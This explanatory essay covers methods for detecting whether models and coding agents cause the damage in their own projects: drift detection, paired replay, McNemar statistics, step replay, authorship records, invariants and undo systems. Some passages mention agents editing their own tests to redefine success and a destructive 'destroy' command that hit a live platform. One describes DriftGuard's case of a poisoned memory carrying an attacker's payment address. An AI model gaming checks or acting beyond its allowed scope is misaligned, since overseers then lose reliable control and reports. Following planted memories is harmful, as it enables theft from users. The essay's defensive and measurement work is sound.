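*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* describes a controlled experiment to test whether a model's predictions are causing the data to shift. The method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection (CB-PDD), replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern and reverses the pattern at fixed intervals. If the data change in step with the reversals, the predictions are probably the cause.

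Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by income on a scale from −1 to 1. With the paper's default settings, the procedure has three stages:

1. For the first 1,000 applicants, predict repayment for everyone above zero and default for everyone below. Reverse the two predictions for the next 1,000, and keep alternating for 100,000 applicants.
2. Within each block of 1,000, compare the first 100 applicants with the last 100. For each class (those who repay and those who default), calculate how its density changed, keeping cases where the pattern was right (group A) apart from cases where it was wrong (group B).
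3. Use a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all these changes and checks whether one group tends to have higher values than the other. Report performative drift for that class if p is below 0.01.

If approving someone attracts similar applicants, people who repay will become more common above zero in one block of 1,000 applications and below zero in the next. A recession would also change who applies, but that change would not switch sides with each block.

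The researchers tested the method on simulated data, in which each prediction of a chosen kind made similar cases slightly more or less common. The strength σ is the size of that change. These are the detection rates in two of the set-ups, where σ = 0 means the predictions had no effect:

| Strength σ | Predictions make similar cases rarer | Only one class responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
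| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

Across all the experiments, the false detection rate was between 0% and 20%. The paper calls this low, but a threshold of 0.01 should produce false detections in about 1% of runs for each class, so the p-values are not reliable as reported.

ADWIN, an ordinary drift detector, did better than CB-PDD at most feedback strengths when it monitored a model that was changing the data, although it would have raised the same alarm for an external shift. DDM, another ordinary detector, never detected anything because it responds only to rising errors, and the feedback in these simulations could make the model's errors rarer. A team that watched only its agent's failure rate could miss a self-induced shift for the same reason.

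CB-PDD requires that external changes come no faster than the reversals. A group that slowly drifts across the dividing line within a block can cause a false alarm or hide a real effect. The method can detect a shift only while it is in progress, because the data stop changing once the model has pushed them to a stable state. It also needs enough cases of each class, and it failed on credit-card data in which only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. It worked well on loan and drinking-water data, but the researchers had added the feedback to all three datasets themselves because they knew of no real dataset with confirmed performative drift.

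The method also requires someone to accept deliberately wrong predictions. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller variations, such as slightly different prices in different local markets, and derives confidence intervals for the model that retraining settles on. In the earlier coin example, raising the forecast parameter from 0.20 to 0.25 raises the chance of heads after a positive signal from 74% to 75%, so the strength of the influence is 0.01 divided by 0.05, or 0.2. However, reliably distinguishing 74% from 75% would take about 30,000 flips at each setting.

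### Deliberate variation for a coding agent

Deliberate variation is still only a proposal for coding agents. A team could try it without having the agent write bad code, by varying a practice whose value it is unsure of. For example, it could pick half of a project's modules at random and require the agent to look for an existing function before writing a new one in those modules. If later tasks went better there than in the other modules, outside causes would be unlikely to explain the difference, because the modules were chosen at random.

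Reversing the rule every month, as CB-PDD does, would work badly because edits persist. Duplicate functions from March would still be there in April, after the rule had changed. Each module would need to keep the same rule throughout, unlike in context swapping, which moves learners between copies.

A fault in a shared module would still affect every module that uses it, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should. Twenty modules also give only twenty independent observations, however many tasks the agent completes in them. The result would show the difference between two editing rules, not the effect of using an agent.

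### Paired replay

A team can check more directly whether a project has become harder to work on by giving an agent the same tasks on an old copy and the current one. For example, a team could save a snapshot in January, then run 100 tasks on both versions in June, using the same model, prompt and tools and a fresh session for each run. It would then discard the agent's changes so that the comparison doesn't alter the project. The tasks must make sense in both versions, and their tests must run in both.

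| | Passes on current project | Fails on current project |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on snapshot | 58 | 12 |
| Fails on snapshot | 4 | 26 |

In this invented example, the agent passes 70 tasks on the snapshot and 62 on the current project. The 84 tasks with the same result in both versions say nothing about which is harder. If the versions were equally hard, each of the other 16 would be as likely to fall one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is

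p = 2 × [C(16,0) + C(16,1) + C(16,2) + C(16,3) + C(16,4)] / 2¹⁶ = 2 × 2,517 / 65,536 ≈ 0.077

where C(16,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 16 tasks. Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. A result of 0.077 is suggestive but misses the usual threshold of 0.05. With 200 tasks and the same proportions, the split would be 24 to 8 and p about 0.007. The estimated harm is 8 percentage points either way, but the larger test gives much stronger evidence for it. If the true rates were 12% and 4%, a test with 100 tasks would reach p < 0.05 less than half the time, and one with 200 tasks about three-quarters of the time.

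Two runs of the same task tend to have the same result, so running each of the 100 tasks twice is not a substitute for running 200 tasks. Repeated runs do help measure noise, however. *Change2Task* (2026) compared agents on original tasks and on regenerated versions of them, with 2,400 pairs of runs. Agents solved 975 of the originals and 977 of the new versions, but in 268 pairs (11%) they solved only one of the two: the original in 133 pairs and the new version in 135 (p = 0.951). In the invented example, noise alone could account for about 11 of the 16 split results, so the team could not assume that each of the 12 tasks failed because of something in the current code.

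A snapshot also has to include everything the tasks depend on. *Returning to Development States* (2026) tested agents on a task whose progress was stored in a database outside version control. The agents succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts from a snapshot of the whole machine and in none of 5 when the researchers restored only the source code. For the Lyon import, a snapshot without the database would leave out the missing sales.

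A team that doesn't record small details of its test procedure could mistake a change in its test environment for a change in its code. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reran 1,929 recorded results from a project in which coding agents modify themselves, and found that set-up changes left uncommitted in the original runs had been committed in newer test environments.

### Human-written comparison branches

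Even a clear result from paired replay shows only that the project has become harder. Between January and June it also grew, colleagues edited it and libraries changed. To attribute the difference to the agent, the team would need a third version, in which people had carried out the same requests from the January snapshot, with the same outside changes. Two invented outcomes show why:

| Version | Tasks passed, first outcome | Tasks passed, second outcome |
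|---|---|---|
| January snapshot | 70 | 70 |
| June, after the agent's edits | 62 | 62 |
| June, after people's edits | 63 | 70 |

In the first outcome, almost the whole decline would have happened without the agent, while in the second, the agent's edits are the likely cause. The comparison with January is the same in both, so running more tasks on the snapshot could not show which outcome occurred. The team would have to apply the paired test to the two June versions.

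*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* uses this design for a single earlier edit. The study had no people build on the agents' code, which would have required many developers, so it doesn't show whether that code is also harder for people to extend. Deng and colleagues also compared agents working on developers' code with agents working on their own code, but the session history differed between the two conditions as well.

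Comparing one agent-written version with one human-written version can't show whether the gap between them is typical. A different group of people might have produced a June version on which the agent passed 66 tasks, and a second run of the same agent might have avoided its worst edit. Testing 1,000 tasks on the same two versions would only measure the gap between them more precisely. Researchers need several independent histories of agent edits and of human edits to tell whether the gap is typical.

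This comparison is practical in benchmarks because open-source developers have already written the human version. A company would have to pay people to repeat six months of work. A cheaper option is to repair one suspicious edit in a copy of the current project and run the later tasks on both copies. This can show whether that edit causes failures, but not whether people would have made the same mistake.

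### Replaying single steps and memories

The same approach can help find which step in an agent's run caused a failure. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, returns to a chosen step, lets the agent decide again and continues the run many times to see how often the failure recurs. Asking a language model to read the record and name the faulty step works poorly, and the best accuracy on a benchmark Shah cites was about 14%.

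Responsibility is harder to divide when a failure requires two steps. Grigorev's database loss required both unpacking the archive and later running the "destroy" command. Omitting either step would have prevented the loss, so testing them one at a time would make each look fully responsible. Shah uses the Shapley value, which averages a step's effect over all combinations of the other steps. In an artificial case where two steps jointly caused a failure, the method attributed 0.44 to one and 0.45 to the other, out of a total effect of 0.91.

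Shah validated the method only on artificial cases with a known answer and excluded tools with real side effects. Hosted models can also respond differently to identical input, so a replay has to produce a range of outcomes rather than one. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) calls replay in open environments an unsolved problem, since nobody can return the outside world to an earlier state.

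Stored notes are easier to replay than live systems. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores an agent to the moment before an action, neutralises one of its retrieved memories and lets it continue. In one example, a flight-booking agent retrieves five memories, including a harmless one that looks suspicious and an ordinary-looking one that contains an attacker's payment address. Only neutralising the second prevents the theft. Each memory requires a separate replay, so *DriftGuard* runs the replays in advance and trains a faster model to predict their results. Most of the work concerns memories planted by attackers, but an agent's own mistaken notes could have the same effect.

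### Checks on code

Version-control records are the easiest evidence of authorship to obtain. The command "git blame" shows who last changed each line and when, and Deng and colleagues used it to determine which pieces of development depended on earlier ones. The command "git bisect" finds the commit that broke a test by repeatedly halving the history, so searching 1,000 commits takes only about ten runs of the test.

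Authorship alone doesn't establish blame. If an agent wrote 90% of a project, it would probably have written about 90% of the faulty lines even if its code were no worse than anyone else's. Authorship records can also be wrong, since developers often commit an agent's work under their own names, and a commit that only reformats a file replaces the original author's name. Bisecting needs a test that exposes the fault, and in the Lyon example the agent's test would have passed from the day it was written.

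Records of code also leave out actions on data and running services. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) describes a log that records an identifier, time, source and status for every action, along with a graph of which actions depend on which. If an action fails, the system can find the later actions that relied on it and undo or replan them.

Long-run regression tracking means rerunning all old tests after every task and recording when each breaks and recovers, as Deng and colleagues did with error chains. The useful figure is the number of newly broken tests per task, which should rise if faults cause further faults and the tasks stay equally hard.

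Deng and colleagues fitted a curve to the cumulative score, y = a(1 − e^(−bx)), where x is progress through the tasks, a is the ceiling and b sets how quickly the curve flattens. Scores from clean snapshots rose almost in a straight line, while those from the agents' own repositories levelled off. The curve would also flatten if faults merely persisted.

Tests that fail at random can look like regressions. Deng and colleagues ran their tests three times to filter these out, which removes the least reliable ones. But a test that fails 10% of the time still has a 73% chance of passing three times in a row.

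Trends in complexity are easy to misread, though easy to collect, because complexity usually grows with a project, whoever writes it. Orlanski and colleagues compared 321 human repositories before and after January 2024 and found that 59% had more structural erosion afterwards, though the typical increase was only 0.014. Rising complexity is therefore weak evidence that an agent is at fault. Static measures have also been poor predictors of whether the next task succeeds. They are more useful for choosing which files to inspect.

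Preventing an agent from editing its tests keeps it from redefining success. The project examined in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* removes an agent's changes to test files before grading. This protection has to cover every check. *Nidus* (2026) describes a system that accepts a change to a project only if the change satisfies written rules. In a trial, researchers tried to delete each of 49 elements, and the system blocked 32 of the deletions. It blocked none of the ten deletions of the rules themselves, because the trial version had not marked the rules as permanent.

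A protected test also has to be correct. If the team had locked the agent's test for the Lyon import, the bug would have been harder to fix. Requirements change, so someone with authority to edit protected tests has to keep them up to date.

### Checks on live systems

With a live system, the most useful check comes before an action. The agent or its operator writes down what the action should affect, and a program compares this with what it would affect now. A mismatch of this kind alerted Grigorev to the duplicates. The same comparison before the later "destroy" command would have shown that a command meant to remove only duplicates would also affect the live course platform. The program has to read the current state just before the action, because the agent's own work may have made an earlier reading out of date.

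A data invariant is a rule that should always hold. For example, every row in a shop's sales file should end up either in the database or on a list of rejected rows. In the Lyon example, 50 of the 200 sales reached the database and the other 150 weren't on any list. Checking the invariant would have revealed the problem on the first night, even if nobody knew about decimal commas. Like a protected test, an invariant helps only if the agent can't relax it.

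Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, combine checks with undo in a system of agents that repair cloud services. They call their rule transactional no-regression. It scores how badly the service is doing as

μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × lost capacity

where the w's are weights and a complete outage counts as infinitely bad. For each attempted repair, the system takes these steps:

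1. It gives one agent the sole right to make changes and records the current state.
2. The agent runs up to 20 commands.
3. The system calculates μ again. If μ is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise the system undoes them in reverse order.

A repair may make things worse (raise μ) for a while. In one example, an upgrade raises μ from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so the system keeps the upgrade. In another, a faulty software image raises μ from 15 to 30, so the system restores the earlier state. Every attempt either leaves μ no higher than before or returns it to its old value, so μ can never end up above its starting point.

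That guarantee holds only if undo is exact. STRATUS blocks actions that it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The researchers acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult when an application has its own internal state or communicates with the outside world.

They tested three versions on 13 repair problems in a simulated cloud, using GPT-4o:

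| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 (15.4%) |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 (23.1%) |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 (69.2%) |

This is also some of the most direct evidence that an agent's own actions can make its later work harder. The last two versions could both try again, but the one without undo had to start from whatever its failed attempts had left behind. No one else was changing the system. The sample is small, the model is old, and the experiment covers minutes of work on one problem, not months on a project.

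On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved half of 18 problems, but in eight problems it relied on restarting a component to clear the simulated fault, which often would not work in practice. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, lists other repair agents that companies use on live services, but cautions that every report on them comes from the company that built the agent. For one of these agents, DualLane, the reported figure for agent-induced errors was 7.1%.

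The rule also works only as well as its measure of harm. In the Lyon example, swallowing the error would have stopped the crashes and cleared the alert. With only alerts, service guarantees and capacity in the score, μ would have fallen and the system would have kept the change.

### False alarms, cost and slow damage

A check that runs every day has many chances to raise a false alarm. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that did not change. The population stability index, a common industry measure that compares histograms, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, but on only 1.6 days on average when each had 200. At five tasks a day, an agent would need 40 working days to produce one batch of 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions, raised fewer than one false alarm in 30 days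 at any batch size. Another detector with few false alarms missed nearly all the changes that Singh introduced, so a low false-alarm rate does not by itself show that a detector works well.

Paired replay has the same problem if a team repeats it every week. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each week, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. Dividing the significance threshold by 52 would prevent most of these false alarms, but among 16 split results, only 15 to 1 or 16 to 0 would count as significant. A quarterly test with more tasks would usually be a better use of the same budget.

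Replay can be expensive. Deng and colleagues put the cost of a full run of their 98 milestones at about $500 with Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly $5 each. At that price, running 100 similar tasks on two versions of a project would cost about $1,000. Authorship records and invariants cost almost nothing to run, so a team could use them constantly and replay tasks only when they suggest a problem.

Slow damage may not appear in test results. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) gave agents successive tasks in real repositories under three memory settings. The success rate stayed between 27.7% and 30.4% in every setting, but a measure of duplicated code ranged from 46.7% to 70.7%. When agents could see the full source of their earlier work, they rewrote something instead of reusing it in 94.7% of the task sequences.

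Detecting gradual change also requires a fixed point of comparison. If a project's success rate falls by 8 percentage points over 50 weeks, the average difference between one week and the next is 0.16 points, which is too small to detect with any practical number of tasks. Some drift detectors make this worse by adopting the new conditions as their reference after each alarm. Comparing against a snapshot from the start of the project avoids the problem, but after a year many current tasks will depend on features that the snapshot lacks, and those that still run on both versions may no longer resemble the agent's ordinary work.
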